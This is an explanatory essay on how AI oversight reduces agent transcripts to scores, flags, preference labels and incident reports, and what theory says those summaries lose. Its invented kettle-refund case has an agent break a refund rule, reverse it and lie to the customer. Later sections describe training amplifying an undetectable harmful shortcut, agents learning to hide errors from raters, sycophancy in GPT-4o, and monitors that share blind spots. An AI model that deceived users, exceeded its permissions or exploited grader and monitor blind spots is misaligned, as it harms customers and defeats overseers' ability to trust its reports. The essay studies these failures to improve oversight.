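# What AI oversight loses when model behavior is reduced to scores, flags, labels and reports

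## How AI oversight turns behavior into scores, flags, labels and reports

AI oversight means checking what AI systems do. Developers and outside evaluators test a model before release. Afterwards, companies monitor how it behaves with customers, and regulators may ask for evidence that it is safe. Most of the people involved read a short substitute for the behavior and seldom read the behavior itself. The substitute may be a benchmark score, a flag from an automated detector, a preference label from a rater or a user's click, or an incident report written after something went wrong.

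Each of these signals comes from a transcript, the full record of one run or conversation. Engineers also call it a log or a trace.

### What a transcript contains

For a simple chatbot, the transcript is little more than the conversation. Much oversight now concerns agents, systems in which a language model works in a loop and calls tools, such as a web browser or a company's order database, until it reaches a stopping point. A guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and elsewhere, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, sorts the contents of a log into four groups:

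- what went into the model (instructions, user messages)
- what came out of it (replies, tool calls, and sometimes written reasoning, the text a model produces while working out a step)
- what the tools returned
- metadata such as timestamps and error codes

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that logs should also record the grader's input, rubric and decision, because grading itself often goes wrong.

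AI agents can produce long transcripts. Language models handle text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Across 32,370 agent runs in *Interlock* (2026), a paper on long tasks, the median run had 40 tool calls and about 74,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises, many with novel-length transcripts. Some evaluations now reach billions of tokens. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined a single run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The run generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the main agent delegated to helper agents.

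### An invented refund run

This section uses a made-up case to show what happens to a transcript before it reaches the people who rely on it. An online shop accepts returns for 30 days. On day 45, a customer asks for $60 back on a kettle. The shop's AI agent looks up the order, explains the 30-day rule and declines. The customer threatens a bad review and insists twice. The agent then calls the refund tool and issues the $60. One step later, it looks up the policy again and calls another tool, which cancels the refund and restores the order record to its earlier state. It then tells the customer that the refund is on its way and should arrive within five days. The customer says thanks, clicks thumbs up and leaves.

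The agent moved money against the rules, reversed that, and told the customer something false, but the order database ended up as it should be. The customer pressure, at least, is realistic, since Kirgis and colleagues found that simulated customers talked agents into improper refunds and credits.

### Scores: from grader to pass rate to dashboard

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task is one test with defined success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader is the logic that scores a trial. It can be ordinary code, another language model with a rubric, or a person. The outcome is the final state of the environment, as opposed to what the agent said about it.

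For customer service, a well-known grading rule comes from *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Its reward is a product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

reward = (final database matches the target) × (agent's messages contain the required facts)

In the kettle example, the target is an unchanged order record, and the one required fact is the 30-day limit, which the agent stated early on. Both checks give 1, so the run passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not be enough for a successful run, since an agent could, for instance, process a return without the customer's confirmation.

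Some benchmarks also grade the steps an agent takes. *CXBench* (2026), which covers regulated customer service, gives each run separate verdicts on outcome and process, because its outcome checker cannot detect whether a bank's agent made the required disclosures before filing a dispute. But Anthropic's engineers advise against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee, and a strict grader fails them. Their sample refund evaluation combines a check of the final state with a few required tool calls and a rubric for the quality of the conversation. Such a grader could catch the false promise about the kettle if someone had written a criterion for it.

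Evaluators then average the results. Suppose the shop runs 50 tasks five times each and 180 of the 250 runs pass. The pass rate is 72%, and the kettle is one of the 180. The choice of average matters a good deal. If an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task, the chance that it succeeds three times out of three is about 42%, while the chance of at least one success in three is about 98%. Evaluators report both kinds of number, calling the first pass^k and the second pass@k.

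The averages then go onto a dashboard or a public leaderboard. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reduced 21,730 runs to comparisons of accuracy and cost for nine models on nine benchmarks, and they also published the logs.

### Flags: from detector to threshold to review queue

A flag starts with a detector, often a classifier, that estimates how likely content is to belong to a category. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a free detector that returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false verdict for each of 13 categories of harm, plus one overall flag. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which becomes "true", and 0.38 for graphic violence, which becomes "false". The frame's hate score of 0.0000003 also becomes "false", so a reader who sees only the verdicts cannot tell a near miss from a score close to zero.

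Companies respond to flags differently. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run alongside live conversations and can change or stop a response. In worse cases, Anthropic may warn the user or close the account. An older statement, Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes how rules and thresholds trigger reviews and how staff prioritize and queue the cases that need human review.

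No single message in the refund run raises a flag. OpenAI's 13 categories cover harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and none concerns false statements or mistaken payments. Adding another category would not solve the problem, because "Your refund is on its way" is an ordinary sentence, made false only by the cancellation a step earlier. To catch it, the shop would need a monitor (a classifier or language model that checks another model's activity for misbehavior) with access to the tool calls as well as the messages.

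Four terms describe how well any such detector works. Suppose 10,000 runs contain 100 real failures, and a monitor flags 150 runs, 60 of them correctly.

- The 40 failures it missed are **false negatives**.
- The 90 flags on harmless runs are **false positives**.
- **Recall** is the share of real failures that the monitor catches: 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that point to a real failure: 60 out of 150, or 40%.

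Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that for rare and serious events, such as a coding agent deleting a database, evaluators should worry mainly about false negatives, because people can discard a few false alarms by hand.

Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. Reviewers learn precision by checking the flagged runs, but to learn recall, somebody has to search the 9,850 runs that raised no flag. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI ran a monitor for five months over tens of millions of its own internal coding-agent runs, and that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had separately reported. Its recall on those cases was therefore perfect, but this doesn't show how many failures both the employees and the monitor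 missed.

### Preference labels: from a pair of answers to a reward model

Scores and flags mostly help people judge a model, but preference labels are also used to train one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted rewards.

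The collecting is simple. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks one, or in some versions declares a tie, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains. The rater need not be a member of the public: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists experts, other AI systems and automatic checkers as further sources of labels. The standard way to turn these choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a reward r and sets

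P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The probability that a rater prefers the response with the higher reward depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% with no gap, about 73% with a gap of 1, and about 88% with a gap of 2. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

Even when raters rank several answers, developers often reduce the ranking to "chosen" and "rejected" and discard how far apart the answers were, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023). The label usually omits the rater's reason too. If one answer is cautious and the other is short but lacks an important caveat, the label does not record whether the caution or the missing caveat decided the choice.

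A thumbs up is cruder because it doesn't compare the answer with another. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training reward and, in aggregate, to measure how a new model performs in a trial release. The kettle customer, who never saw the tool calls, clicked thumbs up because of the false promise. If the shop trained on that click, it would reward the model for making that promise.

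### Incident reports: from a noticed event to a database

An incident report exists only if someone notices that something went wrong, decides it is worth reporting, finds the form and fills it in. The form typically asks what happened, when, with which system and to whom. An editor or analyst then assigns categories, and the report goes into a database where others can search and count reports. Unlike scores, flags and labels, a report can explain in words what happened and why it mattered.

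Reporting is weakest at the first step, when someone has to notice a problem and file a report. Anthropic's engineers describe user feedback, including bug reports, as sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems, and they add that users rarely explain why something failed. In the refund run, nobody files a report. The customer leaves happy and, when no money comes, may blame the bank or forget about it. Even a customer who complained would probably write only that the refund never arrived, without mentioning that the agent had issued it and then cancelled it.

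Here is the same run as it reaches the readers of each signal.

| Signal | Result | Kept | Dropped | Usual readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Pass | Correct final order record; the 30-day rule stated | The pressure, the refund, the reversal, the false promise | Developers, evaluators, buyers, regulators |
| Flag | None | No message resembled a listed harm | Anything outside the categories; the link between message and tool call | Safety and security reviewers |
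| Preference label | Thumbs up | The customer was pleased | The reason, and the fact that it was false | Model trainers, product teams |
| Incident report | None | Nothing | The whole event | Database editors, researchers, regulators |

### Why nobody passes on the whole transcript

People can't read every transcript from a large evaluation. The leaderboard runs of Kapoor and colleagues cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute as a full-time job about sixty years to read. Dubois and colleagues call reading everything impractical for large datasets and recommend sampling, with extra weight on rare but important kinds of run.

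Language models can do some of the reading, but that also costs money. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a model acting as judge adds more text to interpret and can overstate its confidence. Kirgis and colleagues argue that cost is less of a concern because a judge reads each log only a few times, while an agent has to process its growing context at every step.

Compression can even help the reader. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) asked a language model monitoring questions about long agent runs. The model answered 85 to 87% correctly from a structured summary, compared with 48% when it read the raw trace under a budget cap, and using the summary cost a fifth to a seventh as much. The cap put the raw reading at a disadvantage, and someone has to choose in advance what the summary tracks. Still, a good summary may be more useful to a reader with limited time than a trace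 that is too long to read.

Privacy is another reason to reduce behavior to summaries. Customer conversations contain names, addresses and more sensitive details, and Dubois and colleagues list removing personal details as a step in preparing logs. Anthropic groups conversations into broad topic clusters so that staff can study usage without reading individual chats. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and benchmark makers worry that published logs will leak answers into future training data.

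People also compress evidence about model behavior because they have to make decisions. A developer choosing between two versions of a model, or a buyer choosing between two suppliers, has to put thousands of runs on a common scale. The final decision is often a single yes or no, so somebody will compress the evidence at some point. They can choose how to do it and whether to keep the transcripts available afterwards.

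### Three kinds of loss

Information about a failure can disappear in three places, and each needs a different repair.

Some of the missing information was never recorded. The model's provider may withhold the written reasoning, or the test software may fail to save an error message. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions often come in pieces from the benchmark, the surrounding software and the model provider, which can make them hard to reconstruct. In the kettle example, the transcript doesn't show what happened after the customer closed the chat. Rereading it won't recover that information, so someone has to change what the system logs or ask the customer.

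Other information was recorded but left out of the summary. The kettle transcript shows the refund, its reversal and the false promise, but the pass mark includes none of them. No analysis of the pass mark alone can recover them, a limit that information theory formalizes. Someone with the transcript can recover them by sampling runs or adding a grader, but only while the shop keeps the file.

Sometimes people receive a warning and don't act on it. Before OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, some of its expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The people deciding on the launch weighed this remark against good evaluation results and favorable user data, and went ahead. Better logging would not have changed their decision, because they already had the warning. The update turned out to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and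 OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

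## What theory says a compressed signal can and cannot carry

The kettle run passed its test although the agent broke the refund rule and made the customer a false promise. Redesigning the shop's dashboard or asking a stronger language model to study the pass marks would not reveal that promise. Results from information theory, statistics and economics explain why, and also show when a summary gives its readers everything they need.

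### The data-processing inequality

Let H be a hidden fact about a run, such as whether the agent took a harmful step. Let X be the transcript, and let S be a signal that someone computes from X, such as a pass mark. The mutual information I(H;X) measures, in bits, how much X reveals about H on average. It is zero when knowing X would not change anyone's estimate of H. The data-processing inequality is

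I(H;S) ≤ I(H;X)

and it holds whenever H can affect S only through X. In words, a reader of the signal cannot learn more about the failure than a reader of the transcript could. The inequality applies again to anything an analyst computes from S alone, whether that is a chart, a trend or a second opinion from another model. Careful analysis can make full use of the information in S, but it can't restore the rest.

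Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and 900 of them pass. Of the passing runs, 27 (3%) contain a harmful step. If 3 of the 100 failing runs also contain one, harm is equally common in both groups, and the pass mark carries zero bits of information about it. The transcripts carry all the information about whether a run contains a harmful step, about 0.19 bits per run, provided the step is visible in them. If 30 of the failing runs contained a harmful step instead, a fail would be a warning sign, and the pass mark would carry about 0.05 of the available 0.32 bits, or a sixth. Someone reading only the marks still couldn't tell which 27 of the 900 passing runs contained a harmful step.

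The condition "only through X" excludes a grader who also phones the customer, because that grader has a source outside the transcript and can produce a signal that reveals things the transcript doesn't. The inequality also sets only an upper limit on how much information the signal can carry. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) uses it to argue that no one reading an agent's text could ever detect that the agent had ignored instructions about method. This claim is stronger than the inequality supports, because the text may still contain clues.

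*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a related limit that does not depend on probability, which is that a judge must treat all inputs it cannot tell apart the same way. A grader that checks only the final order record cannot distinguish the kettle run from one in which the agent refused politely and stopped there, so both get the same mark. Harder test cases put more pressure on the agent but do not make the grader better at telling runs apart. Mahran also points out that a pass from a grader that is too coarse for the job looks exactly like a pass from an adequate one.

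### Reading a sample of the passing runs

Someone who still has the transcripts can read some of them. If a share p of passing runs contains a harmful step, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 3% of transcripts are harmful, as in the 27 out of 900, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful transcript, so reading a small sample is an effective check. If harm occurs once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including a case, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 transcripts.

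The reader also has to recognize the harm. A reader who recognizes it only half the time has about a 78% chance of finding a case in the 100 transcripts, down from 95%. An attentive reader who finds nothing in 100 transcripts can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3%, but has learned almost nothing about whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million.

Reading transcripts at random therefore works well for finding common failures that a pass mark hides. To find rare failures, people need another signal to choose which transcripts to read, and that signal has its own limits.

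### When a summary is enough

The best defense of compression is that a summary only has to preserve what the decision depends on. Statisticians call a summary sufficient for a question if, once someone knows the summary, the rest of the data adds no information about that question. If someone flips a coin 100 times to estimate its bias, the number of heads is sufficient because the order of the flips adds nothing. With the coin's bias as H, the two sides of the data-processing inequality are equal in this case.

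Pass rates can be sufficient in the same way. A buyer who wants to know which of two agents completes more tasks of a fixed kind needs only each agent's pass rate and number of runs, because the transcripts would add no information relevant to that question.

More broadly, the statistician David Blackwell, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), called one experiment, or source of evidence, more informative than another if a person using it can do at least as well in every decision, whatever actions are available and however serious each mistake would be. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by dropping detail or adding noise, without looking at the underlying facts again. Blackwell's theorem, as Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues explain in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (2017), shows that one signal is at least as good as another for every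 decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. In 1951 Blackwell proved the full equivalence only for questions with two possible answers, and in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) he removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

Scores and flags computed from a transcript are garblings of it, so the transcript is at least as useful as they are for any decision, provided reading it takes no time or effort. This result does not account for the large amount of time and effort that reading takes in practice.

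It also gives little help in choosing between summaries. A pass mark and a moderation flag may both come from the same transcript, but a reader usually can't reconstruct either from the other, so neither is better for every purpose. The signal with more bits of information can even lead to worse decisions, as Rauh and colleagues show with a constructed example. In a version of their example about agent runs, three-eighths of runs are harmless, three-eighths contain a billing error and a quarter contain a data leak. A reviewer sends each run to the billing team or the security team, earning a point for each error or leak that reaches the right team and nothing for harmless runs. The reviewer can use one of two monitors, each of which shows green half the time and red the other half.

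| Monitor and color | Harmless | Billing error | Data leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, green | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, red | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| B, green | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B, red | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Monitor B provides about 0.66 bits of information about the kind of run, and monitor A about 0.31. But the best use of B earns only 3/8 of a point per run, compared with 1/2 for A. Much of B's extra information is about which runs are harmless, and that adds no points in this job. B would be the better monitor for a team trying to save reading time by skipping harmless runs.

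Narrowing the range of decisions makes more signals comparable. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes the Lehmann order, which covers decisions where both situations and actions run from low to high and higher actions bring more benefit in higher situations. Choosing how tightly to restrict an agent, given how dangerous it is, fits that description fairly well, but deciding which team should investigate does not.

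### When the decision changes

A summary is sufficient only for a particular question, so the same summary can become insufficient when the question changes. Suppose agent A passes 900 of 1,000 runs, and 27 of those passes contain a harmful step. Agent B passes 880 of 1,000, and none of its runs contains a harmful step. For a buyer who cares only about completed tasks, the pass rates are enough, and A is better.

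Now suppose that each pass earns $5 and each harmful step costs $500. Agent A earns $4,500 and loses $13,500, while Agent B earns $4,400 and loses nothing. A stays ahead only if a harmful step costs less than about $3.70, and the buyer can't tell this from the pass rates. Scores are often reused in this way to answer a different question. A company may use a score to choose a model for drafting replies, and later cite the same score when deciding whether to let the model issue refunds.

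Unforeseen failures are harder to handle, because the designer of a summary can check it only against the failures they think of. In the coin example, the number of heads is sufficient if the bias stays the same. If someone later suspects that the coin got bent halfway through, they need the order of the flips, and nothing in the total would lead them to suspect the bend. A pass rate rests on a similar assumption, that a pass means much the same thing in every run.

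Compression is therefore easiest to defend when people name the decision in advance and keep the transcripts in case the decision changes or they discover an unforeseen failure.

### How averages hide rare, severe events

Grading removes some information, and averaging the grades removes more. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database once in every 10,000 runs. Even if the grader marks every such run as a failure, the deletions lower the pass rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. A 90% pass rate from 1,000 runs has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of about 0.95 points, which is about a hundred times larger than the effect of the deletions.

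In about nine out of ten evaluations of that size, the agent would delete no databases. If the developer then released the agent, it would delete about 100 databases in a million runs.

An accurate average can also mislead. An agent that loses $1 on every run has the same average loss as one that loses $10,000 on one run in 10,000 and nothing on the others. A large bank could treat the two as equal, but the second might bankrupt a small shop that could survive the first. Evaluators can avoid this problem with little extra effort by separately reporting the number of severe events and the number of runs they searched, but they first need a grader that can recognize severe events.

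### What happens when a signal becomes a target

In the examples so far, the agent stayed the same while people chose how to summarize it. Training changes the agent, often by rewarding the same signal that people use to judge it.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the problem to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

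In an invented example, an agent can finish a task in two ways. The honest route passes the grader 80% of the time, and a harmful shortcut, which the grader can't detect, always passes. At first the agent takes the shortcut in 3% of runs. Each round of training makes the agent repeat what it did in passing runs, so each route grows in proportion to its pass rate. The ratio of shortcuts to honest runs therefore rises by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, every round.

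| Rounds of training | Runs that use the shortcut | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 81% |
| 10 | 22% | 84% |
| 20 | 73% | 95% |
| 30 | 96% | 99% |

Someone watching only the pass rate would see steady improvement, but the share of passing runs that are honest falls from about 96% to about 3% over 30 rounds. The grader has not changed, and the data-processing inequality holds in every round. The share falls because training has made dishonest runs that the grader can't detect much more common.

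Experiments have produced a similar pattern. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained models against a learned reward, which kept rising while "true" performance peaked and then fell. They measured true performance with a second, fixed reward model that stood in for human judgment, so the result shows how two reward models diverge and is only indirect evidence of what people would have thought.

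Theorists disagree about how much damage optimizing an imperfect measure usually does. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give conditions under which an agent with limited resources, whose goal leaves out some of what its user values, makes the user arbitrarily badly off if it optimizes that goal indefinitely. Letting the user revise the goal over time can lead to better results. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law from a strong one, in which further optimization makes things worse. Which form applies depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. They expect the strong form to be the default and argue that nobody can tell beforehand at what point further optimization will start to do harm.

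*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that a past correlation between a measure and a goal does not justify maximizing the measure, but that not every measure becomes harmful when maximized. The invented example supports this. If the shortcut had passed only 80% of the time, its share would have stayed at 3%, and if it had passed less often, training would have reduced its share. The danger comes from blind spots that let a shortcut pass more often than honest work. Developers can look for these blind spots by testing the grader on runs from the trained agent, since runs collected before training may contain hardly any examples of them.

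### What comparisons reveal about a reward

Preference labels are especially important because developers optimize against them directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's choice between two responses depends only on the gap between their rewards, so several changes to the rewards would leave all the labels the same.

- **Adding a constant.** If every answer to a prompt gains 50 points, the gaps stay the same. This does no harm, because the best answer is still the best.
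- **Moving reward between steps.** When raters compare whole runs, a designer could pay the agent 2 points for entering a stage and take them back when it leaves. The totals would not change. The best behavior stays the same too, but nobody can find out from the labels which step the raters disliked.
- **Stretching the scale.** If raters are perfectly consistent and always choose the better answer, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same labels as rewards of 1, 2 and 300. This can do a lot of harm, because it hides how much better one answer is.

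*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. A kind of data is good enough for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result there. This is close to sufficiency, with the reward function as the hidden fact. The paper also proves that if an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for a purpose, so is everything computed from it.

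*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) restates an earlier result about preference labels under ideal conditions. If raters see the whole run and choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every run up to a single constant, and so they determine the best behavior. Problems arise because real labels depart from these conditions.

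Bradley–Terry infers how strongly raters prefer one answer to another from how often they disagree. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out that almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Bradley–Terry therefore assigns the two improvements the same importance. Most datasets also contain each pair of answers only once, so disagreement on that pair can't be measured.

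Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only better-or-worse labels can pick the best available model in every case. Their main example compares two models on three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 points. Model B gives slightly better answers on the other two, an improvement of 0.2 points on each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is ahead by 99.6 points overall.

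Asking raters how much better one answer is, not just which is better, recovers some of the information a choice leaves out. Whitfill and Slocum had five people state how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. A pair with a full answer about data structures and the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" had a value of 6.34 on the study's scale, while a pair with a more formal and informative answer and a chattier one had a value of 0.13. Ordinary labels would count each as one win. Stating a price took the raters roughly 6 to 10% longer. A model trained on the prices predicted unseen prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone, which suggests the prices contain information the choices lack. No money changed hands, so the figures may not match what people would actually pay.

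### Hidden context and the Borda count

A label also omits the rater's reasons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or a lapse of attention.

Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The authors suggest 80% of users might come from high-income families. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth 10 points to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income student, who finds it a minor nuisance, and that other advice is worth 0 to both.

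- The average value of grant information is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should provide it.
- Grant information wins only 20% of comparisons. Bradley–Terry turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

Collecting a million more labels would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer, because the share would stay at 20%.

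With two options, standard preference learning follows majority rule. With more, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives. This ranking can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A is preferred to each of the others by 60% of raters, so its average is 60%. Answer B is preferred to A by 40% and to C by 100%, so its average is 70%. The reward model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A. The result also depends on which answers the developers included, since A would have won without C.

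Standard preference learning correctly ranks answers by average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. This condition probably holds for many lapses of attention, but not for the grant example, where almost all the variation comes from one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons that depend on hidden context. They add that average value isn't always the right goal, because giving weight to the most intense preferences could let a small, extreme group dominate.

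Some of the lost information is still in the labels before training reduces them to one reward per answer. Strong disagreement among raters about an answer is a sign of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a range of values for each answer. Half of the labels in their dataset rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, with nothing to mark which was which. An ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A model that scored each answer by the low end of its predicted range did so on 13%, and judged helpfulness about as well. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so on about 4%, so having the context was still much better than inferring it from disagreement.

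### Raters who see part of the run

The raters in the grant example at least know what they are choosing between, but people who rate agents often don't. The kettle customer, for instance, clicked thumbs up after seeing the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

Lang and colleagues mathematically model a rater who sees only part of each run, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses the run that seems better on average given that belief. They show that training on the resulting labels rewards an agent for how good its runs look to the rater. This is a problem when the agent's best behavior differs from the behavior that looks best.

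Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. In a version with invented values, the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 points and an openly reported failure −4. A hidden failure is worse, at −5, because the user has no error message to work from. On average, reporting errors openly is worth 1 point and hiding them 0.5.

After a hidden failure, the rater sees a blank log, which could also mean that the assistant never attempted the installation, an outcome worth 0. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance that a blank log means a hidden failure values the log at −1. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 2.5 points on average, against 1 for reporting them, so training favors hiding. Training would favor open reporting only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of their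 own version of this example, the agent switched between hiding and reporting exactly where the theory predicted.

In this failure, which they call deceptive inflation, the agent looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. They also describe an opposite failure, overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value to prove that it did good work. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A software agent might fill the log with detail that the user doesn't want. They prove that an agent that is optimal under the training objective but not truly optimal must show at least one of these failures, provided that what the rater sees depends only on what happened and not on chance. The failures are measured against a truly optimal agent that is not optimal under the training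 objective.

Developers can sometimes correct for what raters don't see, but the labels can remain ambiguous even if the developers know exactly what the rater believes. In the installation example, a successful run looks the same whether or not the assistant had turned off error messages. If the rater considers the two equally likely, the labels determine only the average of their values. If that average is 6, both kinds of run could have a value of 6, or one could have a value of 10 and the other 2. A system that assigned 10 to runs with error messages turned off would again learn to hide errors, and no number of extra labels would correct it.

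In four toy simulations where ordinary training had failed, correcting for the rater's limited view produced the best behavior in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The rater was also simulated, and the designers knew its beliefs. For real raters, Lang and colleagues suggest combining many easy judgments of partial views with a few more laborious judgments of complete runs, or letting raters question the agent about what they cannot see. Both suggestions give the rater information missing from the original label, which, by the data-processing inequality, no further processing of that label could recover.

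### The arithmetic of two imperfect channels

A second channel can supply missing information too, but how much it helps depends on whether it misses the same failures. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of failures. The share that both miss is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

If monitors A and B each miss 20% of failures and make their mistakes independently, together they miss 4%, or 40 of every 1,000 failures. If B instead misses 75% of the failures that A misses, together they miss 15%, or 150 of every 1,000.

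| | Independent misses | Mostly shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors catch it | 640 | 750 |
| Only A catches it | 160 | 50 |
| Only B catches it | 160 | 50 |
| Neither catches it | 40 | 150 |

Adding monitors does not necessarily solve the problem. If 15% of failures are invisible to any monitor that reads only an agent's messages, ten such monitors will still miss at least 15%. Adding a much weaker monitor that reads the tool calls could be more useful. If a message monitor missed 15% of failures and a tool-call monitor independently missed 40%, the pair would miss 6%.

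According to Mahran, another monitor adds something if and only if it can distinguish at least one pair of situations that none of the existing monitors can. Blackwell proved that when two experiments are independent, replacing one with a more informative experiment never makes the pair less informative. This result does not guarantee the same for monitors that share their mistakes.

People also have to look at the channels together. The false promise in the kettle run can be found only by comparing the messages with the order record. If the evidence from each channel is first reduced to "no alert", a reviewer who sees only those two results cannot detect the contradiction. Combining the channels before reducing them to flags can therefore reveal failures that combining the flags cannot, although extra channels may also add false alarms.

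Shared misses are hard to notice from the monitors' own records. In the table's case of mostly shared misses, suppose a team tests monitor A against the 800 failures that monitor B caught. A missed only 50 of them, so its miss rate appears to be about 6% when it is really 20%. Testing B against the failures A caught gives the same figure. Both tests understate the miss rate because they leave out the 150 failures that both monitors missed.

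## Experiments on preference labels

The theory of preference labels assumes that raters have preferences, which their labels report. In the grant example, the reward model never learned the students' incomes, but each student at least knew whether the information was useful. Experimenters have tested this assumption by asking people the same question twice and by secretly swapping their choices. They have also trained models on people's approval and checked what the models learned.

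### Raters who contradict themselves

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard name for training on preference labels. They place responses on a spectrum, from those that reveal nothing about a rater's values to those that reveal a lot:

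- A non-attitude reveals nothing. The rater has no view and answers because the task demands it.
- A measurement artifact also reveals nothing, because the rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task.
- A constructed preference reveals a little. The rater puts it together on the spot, and different wording might have produced a different answer.
- A genuine preference reveals the most, and stays much the same over time and across wordings.

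A single label can't show which of these it is, so the diagnostics all involve repeated ratings. A rater can score the same item on two occasions, the same request in two wordings, the same two answers in both orders, or several items that involve one value. Repetition still misses consistent differences in how raters interpret a word. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both look consistent.

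Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 people's ratings of the harmfulness of 150 requests, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues checked how often the same person scored two near-identical items at least 15 points apart. The median rater did so on 56% of near-identical pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The overall rate for PRISM is less certain, because the paper reports 20% in the main text and 55% in a robustness check on a much larger set of pairs.

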